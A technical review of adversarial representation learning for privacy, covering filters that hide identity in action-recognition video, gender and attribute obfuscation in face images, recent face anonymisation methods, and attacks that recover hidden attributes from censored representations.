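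Entropy has a corresponding limit. Roy and Boddeti give 2.3 as the ideal entropy for the CIFAR-10 adversary, which is the value for ten equally likely classes. But knowing whether the picture shows a living thing narrows the choice to six classes or four, so the average entropy is then at most 1.63. Roy and Boddeti report an entropy of 2.26 for one encoder with 97.1 per cent accuracy on Y. Even allowing for the predictor's errors, the best possible adversary's entropy would have been at most about 1.76.

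Klein and Nabi repeated the CIFAR-100 task in 2025 and also give 1 per cent as the bound for the adversary. They reached 82 per cent accuracy on the group and 16 per cent on the class. Each group contains five classes, so guessing a class within the predicted group would give 16.4 per cent. Allowing for rounding, the classifier they trained afterwards did no better than that. Class accuracy could fall further only if the group were predicted less well or the test were weaker.

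### Leakage beyond the label

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call this floor the fundamental leakage and define it for any task as the accuracy with which the best attacker can predict S from Y alone. This leakage can be hard to foresee. For example, in a set of face photographs labelled with many attributes, attractiveness and sex labels are correlated, so somebody who sends a picture to a service that rates attractiveness also reveals something about their sex.

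Reaching the floor is easy if the input determines Y. An encoder for CIFAR-10 could output only "living" or "not living". Stadler and colleagues prove that reaching it is impossible when the encoder has to protect every attribute at once and every input leaves some doubt about the label, as with judgements of attractiveness. If R makes predictions of Y 1.6 times as accurate as guessing, it also improves predictions of some other attributes by about the same factor or more, even for an attacker who already knows Y.

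This does not rule out hiding one chosen attribute. For that narrower problem, *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) proves a lower bound on the trade-off between hiding the attribute and accuracy, but finds that adversarial methods are effective against attackers and often give the best balance. Stadler and colleagues also found that censoring limits leakage of the chosen attribute. In their face data, though, they saw an effect they compare to whack-a-mole, in which leakage of another attribute rose when they censored the first.

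In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) retrained the entropy method to detect smiling in photographs of celebrities while hiding whether the person was male. The floor here is 58.0 per cent, the accuracy on S that is possible from knowing only whether the person is smiling. Their ordinary attacker scored 55.2 per cent on the entropy method and 56.4 on an unprotected encoder. When they trained a larger attacker for ten times as many passes through the data, with four different step sizes, the scores rose to 57.1 and 57.2, and the small benefit of the entropy loss disappeared.

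Their own method scored lower, at 54.8 per cent with the ordinary attacker on the full set of runs. But another attacker, which saw only the method's predictions about smiling, reached 57.4 per cent. These predictions can be calculated from R, so the ordinary attacker, which had access to R, should have done at least as well. The 54.8 per cent figure therefore understates the leakage.

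## Recognising actions in video while hiding personal attributes

Many home cameras send their video to a company's servers, because recognising what people are doing takes more computing power than the camera has. The owner might want the servers to detect a fall without identifying who fell. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, proposed a learned filter that runs inside the camera and alters every frame before it leaves the house. The filter had 1.3 million parameters, while the network that recognised actions had more than 70 million and took 45 times as long to run. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended this work in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition*, adding further experiments and a new data set.

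### The filter and its opponents

The filter is the encoder, and R is the altered video. The predictor, the video network C3D, takes 16 frames at a time and identifies the action, Y. The adversary is an image classifier that estimates S from each frame separately, and the program averages its estimates over the 16 frames. The system has no decoder because nobody needs to watch the altered video.

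In the notation of Edwards and Storkey's loss, the aim is

min over encoder and predictor of [E + β × max over a in 𝒜 of D_a],

where 𝒜 is the set of all classifiers an attacker might use and D_a is the negative log-loss of classifier a. One good predictor is enough to make E small, and the company can supply it. Making the second term small requires every classifier in 𝒜 to fail, including those that nobody has built yet. Wu and colleagues call this the "∀ challenge", after the logical symbol for "for all".

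No program can search every adversary in 𝒜, so the encoder must train against particular ones, and it may learn to fool them while leaving cues that a later classifier can use. Wu and colleagues reward the encoder when the adversary's predictions have high entropy, as Roy and Boddeti did a year later, but Wu and colleagues' main remedies change which adversaries the encoder trains against.

### Restarting and ensembles

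Restarting gives the encoder a fresh opponent several times during training:

1. Train the encoder, predictor and adversary in turns until the encoder stops making progress against the adversary. In practice, Wu and colleagues restarted every 100 iterations.
2. Replace the adversary's parameters with random numbers.
3. Freeze the encoder and predictor, and train the new adversary on the current altered videos until it predicts S well.
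4. Unfreeze the other networks and continue.

The third step resembles the test with a later classifier, except that the encoder can still learn from the result. Between restarts, the program keeps the adversary strong by training it before each encoder update until its accuracy on the training videos passes a threshold of 95 or 99 per cent. Edwards and Storkey sometimes did the opposite and held back an adversary that was already accurate. However, an adversary can pass the threshold partly by memorising the training videos, so it may still be weak on new ones.

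The second remedy is to train M adversaries at once. The objective becomes

min over encoder and predictor of [E + β × max over i = 1, …, M of (−H_i)],

where H_i is the average entropy of adversary i's answers. The maximum picks out the adversary with the lowest entropy, which is the most confident one, and only that adversary affects the encoder's next update. All M adversaries go on learning to predict S.

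Suppose three adversaries have entropies of 2.4, 2.0 and 0.7. If the objective used their average, the encoder could improve its score by raising the 2.0 to 2.4 without affecting the most confident adversary. The maximum counts only the most confident adversary, so the encoder must raise the 0.7 to improve its score. Once that passes 2.0, it must raise the second adversary's entropy too. This makes it harder for the encoder to hide one cue by exposing another, as long as some adversary still relies on the exposed cue. But nothing in the objective makes the adversaries learn different cues. The maximum also depends on confidence, not accuracy, so it can select an adversary that is confidently wrong.

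### Hiding who is in the video

The SBU data set shows seven people, two at a time, performing eight interactions such as pushing. Y is the interaction, and S is the pair of people performing it, out of 13 pairs. To test the filter, Wu and colleagues froze it and trained ten new attackers on its output: four ResNets, two Inception networks and four MobileNets, all standard image classifiers. The adversaries used to train the filter were other versions of MobileNet. The last column gives the accuracy of the most successful attacker.

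| Treatment of the video | Action | Pair of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 99.5% |
| Downsampled by 16 | 64.4% | 97.2% |
| Faces blurred | 88.6% | 98.5% |
| Bodies blurred | 54.2% | 36.3% |
| Filter, gradient reversal | 80.9% | 85.4% |
| Filter, entropy loss, one adversary | 83.2% | 73.6% |
| The same, with restarting | 81.7% | 60.5% |
| Filter, entropy loss, eight adversaries | 80.8% | 67.2% |
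| The same, with restarting | 82.2% | 47.7% |

Restarting alone cut the attackers' accuracy by 13 percentage points, and the ensemble alone cut it by 6. Using both cut it by 26, with almost no further loss of action accuracy. Blurring faces achieved almost nothing, partly because each person in these videos wears distinctive clothes. Blurring whole bodies hid the pair better than the filter did but made action recognition much less accurate.

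The best filter still leaks a great deal about identity. The best attacker identifies the pair 47.7 per cent of the time, whereas a random guess among the 13 pairs would be right about 8 per cent of the time. The task doesn't require this leak. Every pair performs all eight interactions, so knowing the action barely helps identify who is performing it.

### Hiding several attributes

For more complicated attributes in the 2018 pilot, Wu and colleagues trained one filter on two data sets, because no public videos had labels for both actions and private attributes. The filter had to preserve actions in UCF101, a collection of 13,320 videos of 101 actions, and hide attributes in VISPR, a collection of 22,167 photographs. They chose seven attributes, including semi-nudity, occupation, hobbies, sports and personal relationships.

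The two goals conflict when an action reveals a personal attribute. For example, anyone who recognises weightlifting in a video also knows that the person does a sport. The tests don't detect this conflict because they measure actions on the videos and attributes on the photographs, rather than both on the same images.

The 2019 extension supplied PA-HMDB51, a data set that allows both measurements on the same videos. It consists of 515 videos from HMDB51, an existing collection covering 51 actions. At least three people annotated each video, frame by frame, for skin colour, gender, nudity, personal relationship and how much of a face is visible. The frame-by-frame labels matter because a person may turn towards the camera halfway through. Because the set is so small, Wu and colleagues used it only for testing, and trained the filter and the attackers on VISPR and the rest of HMDB51.

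The attribute scores below are mean average precision. For each attribute, the attacker ranks the pictures by how likely they are to show it, and the score is higher when the pictures that do show it are nearer the top. A random ranking scores roughly the attribute's frequency, so the chance level can be well above zero.

| Treatment | UCF101 actions | VISPR attributes | PA-HMDB51 actions | PA-HMDB51 attributes |
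|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 45.5 | 68.9 | 77.3 |
| Downsampled by 4 | 50.2 | 38.6 | 59.4 | 73.3 |
| Bodies blurred | 47.6 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 68.6 |
| Filter, gradient reversal | 63.6 | 35.9 | 62.9 | 71.4 |
| Filter, entropy loss, one adversary | 64.3 | 40.7 | 65.2 | 70.1 |
| Filter, largest ensemble, with restarting | 66.4 | 34.5 | 64.6 | 70.1 |

On UCF101 and VISPR, the best filter lowered the attribute score by 11 points and action accuracy by 3, a much better trade-off than downsampling or blurring achieved. When both used one adversary, the entropy loss was worse than gradient reversal at hiding attributes, the opposite of the SBU result.

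The size of the ensemble in this experiment is unclear. The extension gives attribute scores for one, two, four and eight adversaries, with and without restarting. All eight scores match, to one decimal place, the pilot's scores for one, two, three and four adversaries. If both sets come from the same runs, the largest ensemble had four members. Its four architectures are also among the ten attackers, which makes this test less independent than the one on SBU.

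On PA-HMDB51, neither restarting nor the ensemble improved on a single adversary. The attribute test is also narrower than it sounds, because Wu and colleagues merged "male", "female" and "both" into one class, "can tell", to match the VISPR labels. The attacker only had to predict whether a person's gender was identifiable, not which gender it was. As in the surname experiment, S records only whether the private information is present.

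Wu and colleagues also asked 40 volunteers to label 30 videos before and after filtering. The volunteers identified the action in 96 per cent of the originals and 58 per cent of the filtered versions. The filter did not hide every face. Volunteers reported a visible face in 40 per cent of the filtered cases where there was one, and 94 per cent of their reports of a face were correct. Wu and colleagues conclude that the attributes were "not recognizable at all", because the volunteers' combined score for precision and recall was below that of random guessing, but the score was low mainly because the volunteers seldom reported seeing an attribute.

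### Whether an ensemble can stand for every attacker

Training against an ensemble reduces only a lower bound on the leakage, and testing with ten attackers also measures only a lower bound. A finite ensemble would be enough if, for every possible attacker, some member did about as well on the finished representation. That is hard to guarantee because the encoder has adapted only to the members.

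The pilot's detailed results on SBU show the gap. Wu and colleagues trained with restarting against up to 18 MobileNets of different widths.

| Adversaries in training | Best MobileNet attacker | Best of all ten attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 45.3% | 57.2% |
| 12 | 45.2% | 57.8% |
| 16 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 18 | 41.8% | 50.6% |

Larger ensembles protected steadily better against new MobileNets, but with 10, 12 and 18 adversaries a ResNet was much more accurate than any MobileNet. The pilot's text gives 41.8 per cent as the highest accuracy against the largest ensemble, but the ResNet reached 50.6 per cent. These are single runs, so chance may explain why the ResNets succeeded against some filters and not others. Even so, their successes matter, because an attacker can train several networks and keep the best.

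Suppose the ten attackers were a random sample of those a company will face, and none of them could predict S. Even then, the company could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 26 per cent of such attackers would succeed. The actual ten were all image classifiers, so the test does not measure protection against attackers that use movement, such as a person's way of walking. Wu and colleagues call the ensemble a "rough discretized approximation" of the full set of attackers. Training against it is a good way to make a filter stronger, but does not justify claiming that the filter protects against every attacker.

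### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Testing has not become much stricter since. Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition*, reviewed 32 papers from 2018 to 2026 and found that fewer than 10 per cent tested their defences against attackers who adapt to them. About 60 per cent released no code. Most recent progress has been in keeping actions recognisable.

Aslam and Nasrollahi (2025), in *Balancing Privacy and Action Performance*, kept the learned filter but limited how much it may alter the action videos. Their loss includes a penalty,

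max(0, RMS difference between X and R − B),

which is zero until the typical change to a pixel exceeds the allowance B. This brings back a form of Edwards and Storkey's reconstruction term. Their adversary needs no attribute labels, because it learns to match views of the same picture and the encoder learns to make the matching fail.

In *From Pixels to Privacy*, Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) remove parts of the video instead. Their network divides a clip into small blocks, each covering 16 × 16 pixels and two frames. Each block's score is the attention it receives from the action classifier minus half the attention it receives from the attribute classifier. At three stages, the network keeps the highest-scoring 90 per cent of blocks and compresses the rest into a single summary.

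Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *Privacy Beyond Pixels*, censor the features that a large pretrained video model computes from a video, leaving the video itself unchanged. They train a small add-on network to give two still frames from the same video unrelated features, which removes information about the appearance they share. Other loss terms preserve performance on chosen tasks and keep the new features close to the old ones.

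All three methods have results on VP-HMDB51, a version of HMDB51 with five attributes labelled for each video. The attribute score is about 76.5 for the original videos and 58.3 for random guessing.

| Method | Action, original | Action, protected | Attributes, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur | 81.1 | 40.9 | 74.3 |
| Wu and colleagues' filter, rerun | 81.1 | 48.1 | 73.9 |
| Aslam and Nasrollahi | 81.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 |
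| Fioresi and colleagues | 72.6 | 72.1 | 70.5 |
| Aslam and colleagues, keeping 90% | 81.1 | 79.6 | 70.3 |
| Aslam and colleagues, keeping 80% | 81.1 | 69.0 | 60.3 |

The newer methods reduce action accuracy far less than the 2019 filter did when it was rerun, though the rerun may understate the filter's performance. On PA-HMDB51, action accuracy fell by about 4 points in Wu and colleagues' own test and by 23 in the rerun that Aslam and Nasrollahi report. One difference is that Wu and colleagues tested the predictor trained alongside the filter, whereas the later studies train a new one.

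Privacy has improved less. Attribute prediction on the original videos scores about 18 points above chance, and the three methods at their recommended settings remove only about 6 of those points. Keeping 80 per cent of the blocks at each stage brings the score within about 2 points of chance, but lowers action accuracy by 12 points. That privacy score comes from a single newly trained image classifier, so a stronger attacker might well do better.

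Results are better on photographs. On VISPR, Fioresi and colleagues reduced the attribute score from 63.6 to 41.1, compared with 54.7 for the older filter, and action accuracy on UCF101 barely changed. Their training uses still frames repeated to form a clip, which may be why the method works better on photographs than on real video. Their approach also drops the lightweight filter that made the original proposal practical for cameras, so the device must either run the whole video model before censoring its features or send the original video to a server.

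They also tested whether their features reveal how a person walks, which single-frame image classifiers cannot measure. Gait recognition fell from 69.7 to 53.5 per cent. Without the loss term that keeps the new features close to the old ones, it fell to 26.7 per cent, but the score for finding when actions occur in long videos, a task outside the training set, also dropped from 60.8 to 3.8.

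## Changing a private attribute that runs through a whole face

Edwards and Storkey left the problem of removing gender from a face for future work. Removing it means changing the jaw, eyebrows, hair and make-up, but the same pixels also show the person's age, expression and identity. A network that hides gender therefore has to alter parts of the picture that somebody wants to keep.

### Obscuring gender in everyday scenes

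In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used photographs of people in ordinary scenes, with 22,826 training images from the COCO collection and 24,301 from imSitu. Their classifiers were trained to identify the objects in COCO images or the action in imSitu images while hiding whether the main person was a man or a woman.

They first showed that an ordinary classifier reveals more about gender than its task requires. They trained a small network, the attacker, to guess gender from only the classifier's scores for each object or action. On COCO the attacker was right 70.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing on equal numbers of men and women. For comparison, they added random errors to the true labels until the labels were only as accurate as the classifier, and trained another attacker on those. That attacker was right 60.5 per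 cent of the time, so the classifier's scores raised the attacker's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. On imSitu the increase was about 20 points.

Balancing the data did not help. The researchers selected photographs so that each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women. The true labels then revealed almost nothing about gender, but the classifiers' predictions still revealed more than the labels did, by 10 points on COCO and 22 on imSitu. The researchers attribute this to unlabelled features, which cannot be balanced. If children appear more often with women and also tend to appear in cooking scenes, a classifier may use children as evidence of cooking, and so predict cooking more often for women.

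To remove such clues they trained against an adversary:

1. Train the classifier's final layers to recognise objects or actions until they stop improving.
2. Train the adversary to predict gender, so that its gradients are informative from the start.
3. Fine-tune the whole classifier to minimise its own error minus λ times the adversary's error, while the adversary goes on learning from batches with equal numbers of men and women.

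In two versions the adversary received features from inside the classifier, at the fourth or the last convolutional block. In a third it received the picture itself. An extra network produced a mask M, which multiplied the photograph pixel by pixel to give R = M × X, and training minimised

β|X − R| + classifier's error − λ × adversary's error.

The table gives the attacker's accuracy on gender, and the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

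| Treatment | COCO, gender | COCO, objects | imSitu, gender | imSitu, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 53.8 | 76.9% | 40.1 |
| Faces blacked out | 69.5% | 51.8 | 75.7% | 37.3 |
| Boxes around people blacked out | 64.0% | 41.8 | 63.1% | 22.8 |
| Adversary on the masked picture | 68.5% | 52.8 | 71.3% | 36.9 |
| Adversary on the last block | 64.9% | 52.5 | 62.7% | 37.9 |
| The same, with balanced data | 54.9% | 39.0 | 57.5% | 30.4 |

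Blacking out faces did very little to hide gender, since clothes and hair remained. Blacking out everything around each person hid gender about as well as the best adversary did, but it probably removed many of the objects people were holding. The adversary on the last block lowered F1 by only 1 to 2 points. Adding balanced data hid gender best but lowered accuracy a lot, partly because balancing left only 6,156 training photographs from COCO.

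The masked pictures show what the adversary had learned to use. The mask sometimes covered the whole person and sometimes only the face or the clothes, and it tended to leave frisbees, benches and skis visible. A mask can only obscure a face, not replace it with a different one, so this method would not produce a usable portrait.

The test is also weaker than it looks, because Wang and colleagues gave the attacker only the classifier's scores, not the features or the masked picture, either of which could reveal much more. They found that attackers of different sizes got similar results (between 68.8 and 71.0 per cent on COCO), but they checked this only for the classifier without an adversary. Pittaluga and colleagues had found that censored outputs can take far longer to attack than uncensored ones.

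### Giving the attribute to the decoder separately

When an autoencoder has to hide gender and also rebuild the face, the two goals conflict directly. Suppose one measurement of a face is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the data contains equal numbers of each. If the representation R contains no information about gender, the decoder minimises its mean squared error by always outputting 0, which gives a squared error of 1 for every face. The encoder can reduce that error only by including information about gender in R.

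Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, avoided the conflict by giving S to the decoder as a second input. R then needs to hold only the information that S does not provide, so the decoder in the example can output +1 or −1 correctly even though R contains nothing about gender.

They used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution for R and draws R from it at random. The objective is

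max over encoder and decoder of min over adversary of the average of [log p(X | R, S) − KL(distribution of R ‖ standard normal) − λ log q(S | R)].

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard bell curve, so one can generate new examples by drawing R from that curve. In the third, q is the probability the adversary assigns to the true S.

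The adversary was needed in practice, though it should be unnecessary in theory because the model behind the first two terms already assumes that R and S are independent. Wang and colleagues tested the method on 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, where S was the digit and R was a list of 20 numbers meant to capture the handwriting. They updated the autoencoder and the adversary once each on every batch of 100 images, for 100 passes through the training data. Without censoring, a network trained to read the digit from R was right 97.1 per cent of the time with an ordinary autoencoder, 84.1 per cent when the decoder received the digit, and 75.1 per cent when the encoder received it too, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

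With strong enough censoring, the accuracy of the adversary trained alongside the encoder fell close to 10 per cent, which is near chance. A classifier trained afterwards might have done considerably better. The conditional autoencoders still modelled the digits almost as well as before, but censoring the ordinary autoencoder, as Edwards and Storkey had proposed, quickly ruined the digits it generated. These results are for handwriting, which is much simpler than a face.

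Someone has to choose the value of S that the decoder uses to reconstruct a picture. The true value restores the private attribute, while a different value changes it, for example turning a handwritten 7 into a 3 in the same style. The new value has to be random, because if a face were always given the opposite gender, an observer who knew this could reverse the change.

### Removing the attribute, then inserting a random one

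Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial representation learning for synthetic replacement of private attributes*, built this random choice into the method, using two image networks in a row. The first, called the filter, removes S from the photograph. The second, the generator, inserts a new value S′. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of photographs with their true values S, and choose each S′ by the equivalent of a coin toss.
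2. Pass each photograph through the filter to get X′, then pass X′ and S′ through the generator to get the finished picture R. Both networks also receive random noise.
3. Update the filter so that the adversary, which tries to predict S from X′, becomes as uncertain as possible. This is the entropy loss that Roy and Boddeti used.
4. Update the generator so that a second classifier assigns S′ to the finished picture.
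5. Update the adversary to predict S from X′, and the second classifier to assign real photographs their true values and finished pictures a third label, "fake".

The third label forces the generator to make realistic pictures, because a crude smile would be labelled "fake" instead of "smiling". The filter and the generator are each penalised for altering the photograph too much. If the average distance between either one's output and the original exceeds a limit ε, its loss rises by 100,000 times the square of the excess.

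The photographs came from CelebA, a set of 202,599 pictures of faces with labels for 40 attributes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Martinsson and colleagues hid smiling, gender, lipstick or age. They then trained a new classifier to recover the true value from the finished pictures, and tested it on pictures it had not seen. These are its accuracies for smiling:

| Networks used | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
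|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 89.3% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Generator only | 90.7% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 78.7% |
| Both | 88.7% | 85.9% | 83.2% | 54.1% |

Using both networks was best at every setting, but only the largest allowance brought the classifier's accuracy near the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Utility was measured by how well existing classifiers could still identify the attributes that had not been hidden. For gender, the combination gave better privacy and utility than the filter alone at most settings, but its advantage in utility disappeared at very large distortions.

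### Why a random value can mislead where a blank cannot

A filter alone tends to leave a feature ambiguous, such as a mouth that is neither smiling nor serious. Few real photographs look like this, so an observer can tell that somebody has hidden something and look for other clues, such as raised cheeks. The ambiguity itself may even be a clue. For example, if most people who ask a website to hide their gender are women, a face without a clear gender probably belongs to a woman.

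An inserted value is definite and plausible but uninformative about the original, so an observer who reads it perfectly has a 50 per cent chance of being right about the original. Martinsson and colleagues tested how often classifiers trained on the original photographs read the inserted value correctly. For smiling, they did so in 82.4 per cent of pictures at the smallest allowance and 91.2 per cent at the largest. For gender, the figures were 72.9 and 90.3 per cent.

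This works on observers who trust the picture. Someone who knows the method can ignore the visible smile and look for traces of the original one. At the smallest allowance, the ordinary classifier detected the inserted value so often that it could have been right about the original at most 67.6 per cent of the time. The classifier trained on finished pictures was right 88.7 per cent of the time. Testing only with existing classifiers would therefore have greatly overstated the method's privacy.

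The generator protected the attribute so poorly on its own because it did not have to alter every picture. It can return the photograph unchanged when S′ happens to equal S, and has to edit it only when the two differ. An attacker who can detect edits can therefore work out S by reading the visible value and reversing it if the picture has been edited. The filter is meant to prevent this by removing S from every photograph, so that the generator always has to make up a value.

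StarGAN, a well-known network for changing attributes of faces, failed in a similar way. Its pictures looked very convincing to people, yet new classifiers recovered the original attribute about 90 per cent of the time. Martinsson and colleagues suspect this is because training normally rewards edits that the network can undo, which favours keeping hidden traces of the original. But they also tried setting that reward's weight to zero and mention no setting that worked, so the reward is probably not the whole explanation.

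### What remains exposed

The method hides one attribute and tries to preserve everything else, including features that reveal it. In CelebA, smiling has a correlation of 0.68 with high cheekbones and 0.53 with a slightly open mouth. An observer who can still see the original cheekbones learns something about the original smile. Hiding lipstick raises the same difficulty, because in these photographs it is closely linked to being female. After the networks replaced lipstick with a random value, classifiers' predictions for lipstick and for being male still had a correlation of −0.44. Since the new value was random, the generator had probably changed the apparent gender of some faces along with the lipstick. Martinsson and colleagues conclude that these attributes can't be entirely separated.

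The method also leaves identity exposed, because the limit on distortion keeps each picture close to the original and nothing in the loss penalises preserving the features that make a person recognisable. Their tests did not include face recognition. Recognition matters more for gender than for smiling, because anyone who recognises a person usually knows that person's gender already, or can look it up, whatever value the generator has inserted. A smile changes from one photograph to the next, so recognising the person reveals much less about it.

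### Face anonymisation in 2025 and 2026

Most current work on faces has the opposite goal of changing the identity while keeping the gender. For example, *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lowers a method's usefulness score if it changes a person's apparent age, gender, ethnicity or expression. A method that scores well by this standard does not solve Edwards and Storkey's problem, though it might prevent a recogniser from identifying the person.

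Many recent systems use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Kung, Varanka and colleagues (2025), in *NullFace*, anonymise a photograph with an existing diffusion model, without further training. They work backwards from the photograph to the noise from which the model would reproduce it. A face recogniser converts the face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for different photographs of the same person. They multiply the embedding by a negative number and use the reversed embedding to guide the model as it generates a new image from that noise. Leaving out this guidance in the early steps helps preserve pose and expression.

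Kung, Varanka and Sebe (2025), in *Reverse Personalization*, instead keep the true embedding and steer away from it. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the identity and once without, and the program combines the estimates as

w × (estimate with identity) + (1 − w) × (estimate without identity).

Here w is negative. If w is −1, the result is twice the second estimate minus the first. The user can also type a description such as "a young woman" to control the new face's age, gender or ethnicity.

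Researchers usually test such methods by measuring the re-identification rate, the share of altered faces that a recogniser still matches to the original person. Kung and colleagues compared seven methods on two sets of portraits, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ. NullFace had the lowest rates, between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent depending on the portraits and the recogniser. Their newer method had rates of 0.8 to 4.8 per cent but produced more realistic pictures. The choice of recogniser made a large difference. For FAMS, another diffusion method, one recogniser matched 24.1 per cent of the FFHQ faces and another 13.9 per cent.

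In a larger comparison in 2026, Wei and colleagues tested 12 methods on 99,928 pictures of 2,069 people, using three modern recognisers. They set each recogniser's threshold so that it would wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people, then counted how many altered faces no longer matched their originals. Only three methods prevented a match for most faces (93 to 96 per cent). Seven did so for at most 27 per cent, and two for none. Wei and colleagues attribute many earlier claims of privacy to tests against a single recogniser, often an outdated one.

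None of the 12 methods was both private and useful on every measure. CIAGAN, one of the three that worked, generates a completely new face, and the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth rarely matched the original. The other two, TI-DIM and TIP-IM, make small pixel changes calculated to mislead recognisers. TIP-IM had the best overall score, 0.61 out of 1. The comparison did not include NullFace or *Reverse Personalization*, so their low rates have not been tested this way.

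### Learning to undo the alteration

A recogniser trained only on ordinary photographs is like the classifier that relied on the inserted smile. A more determined attacker would collect original photographs, run them through the anonymiser, and train a network to turn the altered faces back into the originals. Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) tested anonymisation methods this way in *HYDRO*, training a separate reconstruction network for each method and giving its output to five recognisers.

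Five earlier methods that alter the face directly with an encoder and decoder failed almost completely. With thresholds that allow one false match in 1,000, the recognisers matched 94 to 100 per cent of the reconstructed faces on average, and at one in 100,000 they matched 72 to 97 per cent. One of the five, FIVA, had been among the best in the ordinary test, with almost no matches, but its pictures evidently contained plenty of information about identity in a form that recognisers did not use.

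HYDRO, Rosberg and colleagues' own method, also starts with an encoder and decoder, but then adds a little random noise to the altered face, to destroy faint traces of the original, and cleans up the result with a diffusion model. After the reconstruction attack, recognisers matched 8 per cent of its faces at the loosest threshold and 2 per cent at the strictest. Rosberg and colleagues also correctly argue that nobody can recover the first altered face exactly without knowing the noise, but an attacker needs only enough of the face for a match, so the measured rates are better evidence. HYDRO leaves hair, clothes and background unchanged, and these can also identify a person.

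Attackers can also tamper with the photograph before anonymisation. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) found that a system with almost no matches in normal use leaked identities when they tampered with its input. Retraining its recogniser and filtering the input reduced the leak.

### Where adversarial training survives

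HYDRO still uses adversarial training, but mainly to make the pictures look real. One discriminator judges the whole picture and another concentrates on the eyes. To hide identity, HYDRO uses a face recogniser that stays fixed throughout training. If e is the embedding of the original face and e′ that of the new one, the identity loss is

1 + cos(e, e′).

The cosine is 1 for identical embeddings, about 0 for two strangers and −1 for opposites. The loss is therefore lowest when the new embedding is the opposite of the old one. That would be a poor disguise, because multiplying the new embedding by −1 would recover the original. Making a frozen adversary confidently wrong has the same fault. Real outputs probably have cosines far from −1. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) reports average cosines of 0.03 to 0.09 under three recognisers for another diffusion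 method, close to the value for strangers.

Using a fixed recogniser in training is common. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) surveyed 112 methods in *Face De-Identification* and describe pre-trained recognisers as a standard part of training for those that edit recorded images. They also list AutoDeID, which has discriminators that work against identity. NullFace uses no adversary. The closest current counterpart to Edwards and Storkey's adversary is the reconstruction network in the HYDRO tests, which learns to recover what the altered pictures hide. It is trained only after the anonymiser is finished, so the anonymiser can't adapt to it.

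## Recovering hidden attributes from censored representations

An attacker can learn to undo the censoring of a representation, much as was done with altered faces in the HYDRO tests. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to turn censored representations into something closer to uncensored ones, then used these to predict the hidden attribute. They concluded that censoring either fails or damages the model. Their results support this for the adversarial method they tested, but not for the alternative method.

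### Overlearning

A model overlearns when training for a simple task also teaches it to recognise sensitive attributes that the task does not require. For example, a network trained to tell men from women may compute features that also reveal a person's race or identity. Song and Shmatikov require the attribute to be statistically uncorrelated with the target Y, but the 2020 conference abstract of *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* describes it only as "not part of the learning objective".

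The looser definition fits their experiments better. In one, Y is a person's gender and S is their identity. Song and Shmatikov give the association between the two as 0.044 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (the strongest association). But each person has one gender, so identity determines gender and the value should be 1. The formula divides by the smaller number of categories minus one, which is 2 − 1 for the two genders. Dividing by 500 − 1 instead, for the 500 identities, gives 1/√499, or about 0.045. The same mistake would explain their 0.052 for 365 scene categories and whether each is indoors, since 1/√364 is 0.052. The correction does not undermine the attacks, because knowing someone's gender only roughly halves the list of people they could be.

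### The direct attack and de-censoring

The attacks apply to systems that split a model between a phone and a server. The phone runs the encoder and sends only R, and the server finishes the task. An attacker at the server sees R but not X.

The attacker also has other examples labelled with S and can run the encoder on them. In the experiments, this set was half the size of the model's training set. The attacker doesn't need the encoder's parameters, and the person under attack doesn't have to come from the same data set as the labelled examples.

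In the direct attack, the attacker encodes the labelled examples and trains a later classifier to predict S from R. De-censoring adds a translation step:

1. Train an ordinary, uncensored network to predict S from X, using the labelled examples.
2. Run each example through both the censored encoder and the new network, which gives the pair R and R′.
3. Train a small network T to minimise ‖T(R) − R′‖², so that it translates censored features into uncensored ones.
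4. Train a classifier to predict S from T(R).
5. Apply T and the classifier to the R of the person under attack.

The translated form, T(R), can't contain more information about S than R does, by the data processing inequality, although Song and Shmatikov describe it as leaking more. De-censoring probably helps by making training easier, because the attacker has all the numbers in R′ to match for each photograph instead of a single label. If de-censoring improves the attack, the direct attack had missed information that was already in R.

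### Seven data sets

Song and Shmatikov ran their tests on medical records, four sets of images and two sets of text. The first table shows accuracy on the intended task. The "information method", explained below, is an alternative to adversarial training.

| Data set | Y | S | No censoring | Adversary | Information method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Mortality index above zero | Age, in 9 ranges | 84.33% | 80.16% | 82.63% |
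| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 90.38% | 90.15% | 88.15% |
| FaceScrub | Gender | Identity | 98.77% | 97.90% | 97.66% |
| Places365 | Indoors or outdoors | Scene category | 91.41% | 90.84% | 89.82% |
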